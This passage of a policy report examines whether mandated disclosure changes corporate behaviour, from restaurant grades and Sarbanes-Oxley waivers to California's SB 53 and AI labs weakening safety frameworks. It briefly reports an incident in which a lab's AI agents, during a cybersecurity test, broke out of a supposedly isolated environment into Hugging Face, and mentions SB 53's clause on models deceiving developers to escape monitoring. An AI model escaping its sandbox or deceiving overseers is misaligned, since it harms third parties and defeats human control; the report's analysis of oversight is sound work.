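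It is unclear how much of this decline the inventory caused. Nobody had collected comparable figures before it began, and Congress tightened the rules on air pollution during the same period. Factories also estimate many of their own releases, so a plant can report less pollution by changing how it estimates them. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article based on a range of case studies, finds that forcing companies to reveal environmental information often fails to change their behaviour. The most promising policies it identifies rely more on legal consequences than on persuasion or market pressure.

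Los Angeles County already graded restaurants on hygiene, and in 1998 it began requiring them to display the grade in the window. Leslie and Jin (2003), in *The Effects of Information on Product Quality*, found evidence that diners became more sensitive to hygiene, restaurants' inspection scores rose, and hospitalisations for food poisoning fell by about 20 percent compared with the rest of California. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group at Harvard, reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 percent to 83 percent by 2003.

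Higher grades might only mean that inspectors had become more lenient, so the hospital figures were important evidence. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) checked those figures with more data and better methods in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, and the 20 percent fall did not hold up. They point to the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which had hit southern California. Hospitalisations fall as an outbreak like that fades, whether or not restaurants display their grades.

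Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They still found a pronounced decline in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but not a significant one compared with the rest of southern California. We would expect this pattern if the end of the outbreak explained the decline, but also if restaurants in neighbouring counties had improved too, and we can't tell from the data which explanation is right. The cards probably did make restaurants try harder to pass inspections, but it is doubtful that they prevented much illness.

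The cards also depended on a lot of government work. The county carried out about 75,000 inspections in 2003, and the grades would have meant little without them.

### Workplaces and mines

In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, began to publicise serious violations. Whenever it fined a company at least $40,000, it sent a press release to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*.

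The cutoff allowed for an unusually good test, because a workplace fined $41,000 had probably done nothing much worse than one fined $39,000, but OSHA publicised only the first. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to estimate how the publicity affected other workplaces. They complied substantially better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

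Johnson's evidence suggests that employers worried mainly that their workers would respond to bad publicity in ways that cost the company money. The effect may therefore be smaller where workers have less power. The American Economic Association, which published the study, notes that the decline of unions and local newspapers could weaken it. Frontier labs compete hard for a small number of researchers, so their employees may have more power than most workers. Amodei's claim that responsible behaviour helps Anthropic recruit is consistent with that.

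A study of mines shows that it matters who receives the information. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, so the law mainly put them in front of investors. Christensen, Liu and colleagues (2016) compared mines whose owners had to report this way with mines whose owners did not have to.

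Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports the results of a working paper on 151 registered mine owners. At the mines affected by the Dodd-Frank disclosure rule, inspectors issued about 11 percent fewer citations per hour of inspection, and injuries fell by 13 percent. Another draft gives about 11 percent for both declines. The published abstract, quoted in Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, also reports lower labour productivity. The lower productivity makes it more likely that the mines changed how they worked, since better paperwork alone would not slow production.

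Investors did react to the worst news. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the study, found that a company's value fell by 0.39 percent on average when it disclosed an imminent danger order, which an inspector issues to get miners out of an unsafe area. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $39 million.

The comparison is fair only if nothing else affected registered mine owners differently from others after 2010. In April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at a West Virginia mine owned by a listed company, and other listed companies may have become more careful because of it. The OSHA result is more convincing on this point because of Johnson's cutoff.

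### Surgeons and their patients

Companies can also respond to disclosure by improving the published number without improving what it is supposed to measure. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart bypass patients by surgeon and hospital. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients with a 1 percent risk of death and 10 patients with a 20 percent risk. On average 2.9 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon turns away the 10 riskiest patients, the average death rate falls to 1 percent, although the surgeon is no more skilled.

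The states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of risk that the adjustment misses. In a 2003 paper, the economist David Dranove and colleagues used national data on elderly patients with heart disease to compare the two states with others that had no such reports. They looked at everyone who might have needed surgery, because deaths among those who had an operation could fall even as patients overall did worse.

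Dranove and colleagues found that providers did select healthier patients. The reports also helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but overall, spending rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. The researchers concluded that the reports had done harm, at least in the short run.

An AI lab that had to publish its models' test results could similarly choose tests its models were likely to pass. A lab that had to disclose every weakened safeguard could promise fewer safeguards.

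### Can anyone use all this information?

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure has generally failed. In their view, people encounter far too many disclosures to read, often can't understand them, and don't want to make the decisions the disclosures are meant to inform. Lawmakers keep requiring disclosure because it costs the government little and few people oppose it.

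Ben-Shahar and Schneider made an exception for restaurant grades, which they pointed to as a model for better policies, according to *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier article by Ho. The later dispute over the hospital figures therefore weakens an example that even the critics considered a success.

*Disclosure as Distribution*, written for a symposium on their work, replies that some people support disclosure because they think everyone has a right to certain information, whatever they do with it. On that view, disclosure succeeds as soon as people get the information, whether or not companies change what they do.

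The criticism is strongest for disclosures aimed at ordinary consumers. The mine records and OSHA's press releases worked through smaller groups with more influence over a company, such as its investors and employees. If a lab weakened its security standards, hardly any of its customers would read about it, but a few hundred researchers, journalists, investors and officials probably would. It is less certain that these readers would act, or that the lab would respond by restoring the old standards.

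### The rule after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, had taken a personal stake in partnerships that did business with Enron, so he could profit from deals in which he was supposed to represent Enron. FindLaw's *Corporate Ethics and Sarbanes-Oxley* explains that Enron's directors had waived parts of the company's code of ethics to allow this, and that the public found out only afterwards. A U.S. Senate report faulted the board for approving one of the partnerships "with few questions asked".

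Congress responded in Section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which the SEC (2003) turned into detailed rules. Rodrigues (2009), in *From Loyalty to Conflict*, explains how they work:

- A listed company must disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its chief executive, chief financial officer and chief accountant. If it has none, it must explain why.
- It must make the code public.
- If it amends the code or grants one of these officers a waiver, it must disclose this in an SEC filing called Form 8-K or on its own website. Either way, it has four business days.

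The rule also covers what the SEC calls implicit waivers. If an executive officer learns of a material departure from the code and the company does nothing within a reasonable time, the company must disclose that too. Without this provision, a company could avoid disclosure by ignoring a breach.

The rule closely resembles a duty to disclose a weakened safeguard. The company writes its own standards and can change them at any time, but it must do so publicly. The implicit waiver would correspond to a lab quietly skipping a test it had promised to run.

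### Softer codes and missing waivers

Rodrigues noticed that the rule could encourage companies to weaken their codes, because they have to announce every exception and a looser code requires fewer of them. One guide for lawyers advised that the fewer waivers a company needed, the better, though it also warned against writing a code solely to minimize waivers.

Suppose, for illustration, that disclosing a waiver brings a company 2 units of bad publicity and disclosing an amendment brings 3. A company that expects to need one waiver will keep its strict code and get 2 units. A company that expects to need two will amend the code once and get 3 units instead of 4. A company that writes a loose code from the start will get none.

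Rodrigues found that in SEC filings from the first half of 2007, companies disclosed 56 amendments and 42 new codes, but only four companies disclosed waivers. Three companies' waivers concerned trades or gifts of shares at times when the code didn't allow them. At the fourth company, managers had sometimes flown on a plane partly owned by the company's officers and shareholders, apparently at or below the market price. None of the waivers was remotely like the arrangement at Enron.

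These figures don't show that companies weakened their codes or broke the rule. Many of the amendments may have been routine, and the lack of waivers may be a sign of success if boards stopped granting ones they would once have allowed. Rodrigues thought it just as likely that companies were granting waivers, especially implicit ones, without disclosing them.

Rodrigues and Stegemoller, in *Placebo Ethics*, found a way to investigate this. American companies must separately report many transactions with their own executives, including those in which an executive has a conflict of interest. By comparing these reports with the companies' codes and waivers, Rodrigues and Stegemoller could identify conflicts for which a company should perhaps have disclosed a waiver. They took a random sample of 200 companies over five years and found:

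| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Waivers disclosed under the rule | 1 |
| Apparent violations of the rule | 33 |
| Cases where a diluted code no longer prohibited the conflict | 70 |

Companies therefore avoided the rule by having weak codes about twice as often as they appeared to break it. Better enforcement alone is unlikely to fix such a rule, because the 70 cases of avoidance were legal.

Rodrigues and Stegemoller also looked for every waiver that companies filed with the SEC in the six years after the law passed, and found only 36. Share prices generally didn't move when companies disclosed them, which suggests that the waivers were trivial. The count leaves out waivers that companies posted only on their websites, where most of them appeared, according to the trade publication Compliance Week. Posting waivers there is legal, but it makes them much harder for outsiders to find and compare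 across companies.

### Was the waiver a waiver?

Langevoort (2010), in *Placebo Statutes?*, agrees that the rule produced little of value but disputes part of the explanation. Ordinary company law accepts an executive's conflict of interest if the executive discloses it to the board and independent directors decide that the transaction is fair, so a code that follows this procedure isn't necessarily diluted. If he is right, some of the 70 cases may have been normal practice.

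He puts most of the blame on the word "waiver". The SEC defined it as approval of a "material departure" from the code. But if the code itself lets the board approve a conflict, it is unclear whether approval departs from the code. In 2002, the American Bar Association's committee on securities law told the SEC that such approval did not depart from the code, and asked the agency to say so in the rule. The SEC neither accepted nor rejected the request. Lawyers adopted the narrow interpretation, and Langevoort knew of no prominent case in which the SEC had challenged it. JD Supra, a site where law firms publish advice, has published the same interpretation.

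Enron's code allowed its board to approve conflicts of interest, according to Langevoort. So under the narrow interpretation, the rule might not have required Enron to disclose the arrangement that led Congress to write it.

Langevoort also doubts that a stricter rule would have caught the worst cases, because executives who are stealing from a company will not describe their transactions honestly. He thinks such rules help mainly because they make silence illegal, which gives investors and prosecutors grounds to bring cases later. But this only helps if someone brings those cases, and he could find no high-profile ones under Section 406.

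Some evidence supports the rule. *Study validates effectiveness of Sarbanes Oxley 406 Financial Code of Ethics* (Venzuela, 2016) reports on research that found fewer corrections to published earnings at companies whose senior financial officers had adopted a code. But companies that adopt a code may already be better run. We also can't tell from this finding whether disclosing waivers helps, because it concerns the code itself.

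Most of this evidence is from the rule's first few years. In *A thematic analysis of code of ethics disclosures in SEC 8‐K*, Cullinan, Holowczak and colleagues note that earlier studies of the filings used small samples, and they examine all the filings from 2004 to 2020. The duty was still in force in August 2025, when the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance described it in *Reinforcing Ethics and Oversight in Corporate Governance*.

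### When disclosure works, and how companies get around it

In the cases with the best evidence of success, a government inspector produced the information. OSHA decided which workplaces had broken the rules, and mine inspectors issued citations that mine owners had to publish whether or not they agreed with them. Under the code-of-ethics rule, the company wrote the standard, decided whether it had departed from that standard, and chose where to disclose any departure. The Toxics Release Inventory falls in between, since the government chose the chemicals but the factories measured their own releases.

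The successful disclosures also reached people whose reactions could cost the company money. Neither condition is enough by itself. Los Angeles had both official inspectors and attentive diners, but researchers still disagree about whether anyone became healthier.

The failures suggest several ways that companies could get around a disclosure rule, and some possible remedies:

| How a company could avoid the rule | Example | Possible remedy |
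|---|---|---|
| Write a weak standard, so there is nothing to waive | The 70 diluted codes | A legal minimum for what the standard covers |
| Call the exception an approval | The bar association's interpretation of "waiver" | Require disclosure of approvals too |
| Publish where few people will look | Waivers posted only on company websites | One public register |
| Improve the number without improving the conduct | Surgeons who avoided sicker patients | Outside assessors who choose the measure |
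| Say nothing | The 33 apparent violations | Penalties, and a second source to check against |

The remedies cost money and require a government willing to enforce them. AI transparency laws will need some version of each remedy, since labs also write their own safety frameworks. In some fields, software has made publication automatic by rejecting anything missing from a public log.

A government can also weaken a disclosure duty after companies have adapted to it. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) reports that in May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter, applying its full requirements to fewer companies, and repealing the climate disclosure rules it had adopted two years earlier.

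Rodrigues and Stegemoller suggested abolishing the waiver rule. Companies would instead have to disclose immediately any transaction with their chief executive, chief financial officer or chief accountant in which that person had an interest. A company could no longer avoid disclosure by softening its code, though the government would have to decide in advance which transactions mattered. Under an equivalent rule, an AI lab would have to disclose that it had released a model without a particular test, even if it had never promised to run that test.

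## What must AI labs disclose when they weaken a safeguard?

Under California law, a large AI lab that weakens its published safety framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. It doesn't need anyone's permission. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has enacted one too. The European Union has more power over what labs do, but labs there explain such changes mainly to a regulator.

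### What California requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*SB 53*) in September 2025. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, such as how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what protections it applies and how it manages the risks of using models internally. But the law doesn't prescribe any tests, danger thresholds or protections, so a framework can be strict or loose.

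These companies have several other duties:

- When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the part that outside evaluators played.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- They must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.
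- They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their framework. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The public can read the framework and the reports on new models, though companies may black out trade secrets and sensitive security details. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on incidents, without naming the companies.

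The law defines an incident narrowly. If someone steals a model's weights, the lab has to report the theft only once it has led to death, injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. A government would need to know about the theft much sooner to prevent the harm.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrow eligibility to late amendments. A lab may not punish covered employees for telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If a whistleblower shows in court that the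 report contributed to a punishment, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway.

Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law. But weakening a framework is usually legal, so an engineer outside the safety team who reported it might have no protection. SB 53 also doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist.

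### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53 but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeat violations. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Companies can show that they comply by following a detailed, voluntary code of practice. Most of the leading labs have signed at least its safety chapter, though Meta refused.

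| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| **Changes to a framework** | Public version and justification within 30 days | As in California | New version to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with reasons |
| **Serious incidents** | State agency, within 15 days | State agency, within 72 hours | AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
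| **What the public sees** | The framework, changes to it and a report on each new model | Much the same | Summaries, where they help to manage the risk |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU deadlines in the table come from the code, and the fines come from the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), an American law firm, notes that California makes labs publish information that the EU has them send directly to regulators. A regulator can demand the full text and has the legal power to respond. But a lab's employees, investors and critics can't react to a change they never see, and in the United States they may be the only people who would react.

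The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 and the other two state laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Unlike California, Illinois will also require annual audits from 2028.

### Deleting a promise to pause

Suppose a lab deletes its promise to stop training any model it can't make safe. Whether SB 53 requires the lab to publish and explain the change depends partly on which document contained the promise. The law covers the lab's official framework, which may not be its best-known safety policy. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, and notes in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it meets some legal duties in other documents. A lab could probably delete a promise that appeared only in its voluntary policy without triggering the duty to publish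 and explain.

If the promise is in the official framework, the lab must explain any "material modification". SB 53 doesn't define this term (DLA Piper, 2025). Deleting a promise to pause almost certainly qualifies. It is less clear whether changing "we will run this test" to "we expect to run this test" also qualifies. After the Enron scandal, companies exploited similar uncertainty about the word "waiver".

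The lab then has until 31 March to publish the new framework and its justification. It could release a riskier model on 5 March and explain the change more than three weeks later. The report on the new model might alert careful readers, but it would contain only a summary of the lab's assessments. By comparison, a listed company that waives its code of ethics for a top executive has four business days to disclose the waiver.

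SB 53 sets no standard for the justification, so "Our competitors have not made this promise" would probably be enough if it were true. The lab doesn't have to estimate how much risk the change adds, mark the deleted passage, keep the old version online or get an official's approval.

If the lab trains an unsafe model while the promise is in force, it has broken its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a fine. If it deletes the promise first, it only has to publish the change and explain it, even if it starts training the same day.

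A lab that had signed the EU's code would have less freedom to weaken a safeguard. Signatories commit to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and a lab can't remove that commitment by editing its own framework. It could loosen its criteria for acceptable risk, since it writes them itself. But the AI Office would see the new criteria, and the EU could find that they fell short of the Act's duty to reduce systemic risks. In a serious case, the EU could restrict the model or order the lab to withdraw it, which California can't do under SB 53.

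### Complaints and official responses

The first public test of SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra protections for such a model, in case it behaved deceptively or tried to evade control, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those protections only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and it said the wording was ambiguous.

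The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He said SB 53 only requires a lab to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and change the plan before departing from it.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law. No fine appears to have followed. We can't tell whether officials rejected the complaint, are still considering it or never opened an investigation. The dispute shows how vague wording can protect a lab, because an official who wanted to fine OpenAI would have to persuade a court that the company had misread its own document.

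The break-in at Hugging Face in July was far more serious, but it fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed its role itself.

The definitions help explain this. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was probably far below $1 billion. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is harmed. But that clause excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it, and applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents were in a cybersecurity test at the time, though it is debatable whether that test was "designed to elicit" deception.

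Officials in other states responded without a frontier AI law. In a letter to OpenAI on 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that the company had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated testing environment was isolated. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) describes a coalition of 15 states making such demands. Their letter put pressure on OpenAI but imposed no penalty.

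Supporters of SB 53 judge it partly by whether it produces evidence for better rules later, as well as by its fines. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that governments may choose bad rules if they act early and leave people unprotected if they wait. By the supporters' standard, the gap that the break-in exposed was useful evidence. But the paper also says that California needs to make sure labs report enough about serious incidents, and a law that misses the year's best-known incident is collecting little evidence.

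### How much is a million dollars to a frontier lab?

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $184 million a day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 in just under eight minutes, and New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation in about 23 minutes.

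Suppose a lab of this size skips a promised test, releases a model a week earlier, and earns 1 percent more revenue that week as a result, or about $13 million. Even if the Attorney General were certain to catch the lab and win the maximum fine, the lab would still be $12 million ahead. If the chance of a fine were one in four, the fine would have to be about $52 million to deter the lab.

The cap applies to each violation, so the Attorney General could seek more by counting several. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them. Officials might count a missing test as one violation, or add another for each misleading statement about it. They would need 13 maximum fines to cancel the lab's gain in this example.

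The EU's maximum penalty is much larger and rises with a company's revenue. Three percent of Anthropic's $33.24 billion revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is almost $1 billion, about a thousand times California's limit. The EU has only been able to fine these companies for a few months, so labs don't yet know how willing it is to do so.

Critics called California's law, SB 53, too weak before any lab had tested it. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry, and traded away safety and liability provisions. Because its fines are low, SB 53 depends mostly on how other people react to what labs publish.

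### Would anyone else make a lab pay?

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause is the obvious case to examine, because the company announced and explained it. There is little sign in its accounts that customers objected, since revenue rose 47 percent between the second and third quarters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers even that a disappointing quarter, but he blames rivals' better models, unpopular releases and concerns about how Anthropic retained customers' data.

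Investors didn't visibly object either. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic closed a funding round at a valuation of $380 billion on 12 February, 12 days before the new policy took effect. On 28 May, Anthropic announced another at $965 billion. We can't tell from two valuations in a booming industry whether the company's value would have risen even more if it had kept the promise, but any penalty was too small to stand out.

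Public shareholders can now easily express disapproval by selling their shares, but they can't force a change. According to The Tech Portal, the seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. This arrangement also helps managers keep an expensive safeguard when shareholders want to drop it, so its effect on safety depends on what the founders want.

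Employees have more influence, but there is little evidence about them. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that a researcher resigned in September and accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". His resignation drew a lot of attention, and the company publicly defended its record. But he resigned more than six months after the policy change, and one departure doesn't show that the change made recruiting harder. A better test would compare how many candidates accepted Anthropic's offers before and after February, but only the company could do this.

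Legislators have reacted the most, though mainly to incidents. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, two laws on AI auditors. On 18 September he ordered officials to speed up their work and asked experts how to strengthen the state's rules. The experts included Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 analysis of why AI companies might cooperate on safety. The experts' recommendations, published on 18 November, would let the state set minimum standards, require independent testing, order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement, according to *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026). *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes them as an attempt to fill a gap in federal oversight.

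These recommendations aren't law yet and would affect every lab, so they are a poor way to penalize any single one. A lab that weakens a safeguard gets all of the advantage, but if the state responds with stricter rules, those rules also burden its competitors.

### Does a stock listing make safety statements binding?

Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after the largest public offering on record, at $83 a share. The listing exposes the company to lawsuits from many new shareholders. OpenAI, which doesn't plan to list until 2027, has far fewer potential plaintiffs, although American law also forbids fraud in private share sales.

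Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus misstated an important fact, without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. For later statements, they usually rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5 and must show that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it.

Anthropic's offering consisted of about 980 million shares. If a false statement about safety came to light and the shares fell to $73, a loss of $10 on each would total about $9.8 billion, nearly ten thousand times the maximum fine under SB 53.

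Investors have won money over companies' statements about safety. Massey Energy, which owned the West Virginia mine where 29 miners died in 2010, had told shareholders it was an industry leader in safety. After a court let the shareholders' lawsuit proceed, the company that had bought Massey settled it for $265 million. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after two crashes.

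A lab's liability for a statement depends heavily on its exact wording. If Anthropic had no real plan for the pretraining delay mentioned in its October prospectus, for example, then mentioning it was a false statement of fact. Before the listing, an Anthropic spokesperson also boasted of "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", but courts often dismiss claims like this as too vague for investors to rely on.

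A safety framework could be even harder to sue over. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California considered a lawsuit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's published code of conduct. The court ruled that the code was aspirational and didn't promise that everyone would follow it. A lab could make the same argument about its framework. Investors could reply that SB 53 requires a lab to comply with its framework, whereas no law required Hewlett-Packard's executives to follow every part of their code. That argument might persuade a court, but nobody has tried it.

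Changing a policy isn't fraud. If Anthropic sincerely intended to keep a safeguard when it filed its prospectus and dropped it a year later, the original statement was still true when the company made it. A company that weakens an important safeguard may have to update what it tells investors about its risks, but American securities law imposes no general duty to disclose everything that matters. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also warned investors it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. Such warnings make it harder to sue if the safeguards fail, unless the company warned that something might happen when it already had.

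The biggest limitation is that securities law compensates people who lose money on their shares. Damages under Section 11 start only below the offering price, which was $83 for Anthropic. Its shares opened at $111.50, so they would first have to fall by about a quarter from that level. Buyers may also have to prove that their shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court required in a 2023 case about Slack, a software company. That could be difficult, because Anthropic's employees were allowed to sell some of their shares from the first day.

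If a lab secretly dropped a safeguard and made more money as a result, its shareholders might have no grounds for complaint. The people the safeguard protected would have no claim under securities law, even if the risk to them had risen. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposes a second kind of prospectus about the risks to everyone else. This would inform those people, but they would still need some right to act on the information.

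*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary, examines five restraints that could hold Anthropic to a pause and says four of them are already used up or never worked. The fifth depends on the prospectus. Mowshowitz concludes from that document that Anthropic didn't intend to slow down on its own and that it treated recursive self-improvement as central to its business. The prospectus also mentioned the pretraining delay, but the company could still shorten or cancel it.

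The listing therefore makes it riskier for Anthropic to lie about a safeguard than to remove one openly. It may deter a lab from claiming to run a test that it has stopped running. Such a lie is also more likely to be discovered, because investors' lawyers can obtain internal messages if a case gets past its early stages.

### Do penalties discourage promises?

A law that punishes broken promises may lead labs to promise less. Suppose a strict promise brings a lab 1 unit of benefit in goodwill and recruits, and the lab thinks there is a 30 percent chance it will have to drop the promise later. If dropping it would do the lab 2 units of harm through bad publicity, the expected harm is 0.6, which is less than the benefit, so the lab makes the promise. If a new law raises the harm to 4 units, the expected harm is 1.2, and the lab doesn't make the promise.

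SB 53 could lead labs to weaken their commitments, because it makes a lab's own framework enforceable but requires little of what goes in it. The fines are probably too small to matter much to a company like Anthropic. But lawyers tend to remove commitments that could cause trouble in court, and securities law adds to the legal risk. When a rule adopted after Enron required listed companies to disclose waivers of their ethics codes, they responded partly by writing looser codes.

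Some evidence suggests that labs might do the same, but it is hard to interpret. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced several firm commitments in its voluntary policy with recommendations and goals. The company gave other reasons, including its rivals' behaviour and the difficulty of measuring risk, and those could explain the change by themselves. SB 53 makes only the company's compliance framework enforceable, not its voluntary policy, which suggests that fear of the law wasn't the main reason. Securities law treats both documents alike, so it could have encouraged the change as the company prepared to list its shares.

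Dropping a promise does the most harm when the lab would probably have kept it, or when employees could have cited it as a written standard in an argument with management. It does little harm when the lab would have broken the promise anyway.

The most direct remedy is to set baseline standards that every company must meet, as the November recommendations propose for California, so that a lab can't avoid them by writing a vague framework. Labs could still make stricter promises, and the state could require only that they disclose when they withdraw one. Labs would then be fined only for breaking mandatory rules, which would make voluntary promises less risky. But the baseline is hard to choose, because a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date and labs already struggle to interpret the tests they have.

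Lawmakers could also make labs disclose what testing they did, whether or not they had promised to do it. For each new model, a lab might have to publish whether it ran each test on a standard list, how long the testing took and who checked the results. SB 53's reports on new models are a start, but the lab chooses the assessments and writes the summaries. With a standard list, a lab that stopped running a test would have to disclose that.

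The 30-day rule could instead require labs to publish a change 30 days before relying on it, so that employees and officials could object while the old safeguard was still in place. The law would need exceptions for emergencies and for changes that made the framework stricter. Labs would probably oppose the rule, because if it delayed a major release, it would cost them far more than SB 53's maximum fine. They might also write looser frameworks to avoid the wait, so the rule would work best alongside a minimum standard for frameworks.

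The public also can't tell whether a lab does what its framework describes, and audits would help with that. SB 813 creates a voluntary state credential for organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from January 2029. Neither law requires a lab to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, though an audit may reduce a lab's liability if its AI causes harm. Auditors can't review their own earlier work, and people can't take part in an audit if they were materially responsible for its subject at the lab within the past 12 months.

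That rule prevents some conflicts of interest, but it doesn't stop an auditor from hoping for a job at the lab. One person who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify* now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and a third at the state office that receives incident reports.

Illinois's compulsory audits will begin a year before California's registration rule, and their effect will depend largely on the standard the auditors use. If they only check whether a lab follows its own framework, a lab with a weak framework will pass easily. An audit against a common minimum standard would be harder to pass, and a lab couldn't make it easier by deleting a promise from its framework.

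## When has built-in technology worked better than a rule?

A lab can delete a promise from its framework in an afternoon. Built-in technology limits what a party can do, not just what a contract or policy allows, so changing course takes visible work, time or someone else's consent. In the two-lab example, built-in technology raises *k*, the cost of undoing a safeguard. The best comparison of rules and built-in technology comes from oil tankers, because governments tried both on the same ships at the same time.

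### Two rules for the same ships

After a tanker delivers its cargo, about 300 tons of oil still cling to the walls of its tanks. Crews used to wash some tanks with seawater and fill the others with it as ballast for the return trip. They then pumped the oily water overboard because that was the cheapest way to get rid of it. By the 1970s, this practice was putting about a million tons of oil into the sea each year.

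*Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994) compares two rules that governments adopted to stop tankers from deliberately discharging oil at sea. Both became part of MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships. An abridged version, with most of the figures below, is in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2006).

One rule, in force from 1978, limited the oil that crews could discharge on a return voyage to one fifteen-thousandth of the tanker's cargo capacity, or 10 tons for a ship that carries 150,000. The other rule required equipment. Large tankers built from 1980 on needed segregated ballast tanks, which have their own pipes and keep seawater away from the oil. Older tankers could instead have crude oil washing, a system that cleans the tanks by spraying them with the cargo. Tankers built after 1982 needed both.

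Owners seemed more likely to break the equipment rule. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the cost of segregated tanks at $5 million per ship, plus $1,500 per voyage. A crew could reduce discharges without new equipment by letting the oily water settle, draining off the water and loading the next cargo on top of the oil. Done carefully, this saved oil worth $17,000 per voyage. In 1978 one analyst predicted that compliance with the rule on segregated tanks would be "negligible".

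The results were the opposite:

| Rule | Evidence on compliance |
|---|---|
| **Discharge limit** | In surveys from 1972 to 1977, oil companies' tankers discharged about 3 times the coming limit and independent owners' tankers about 30 times |
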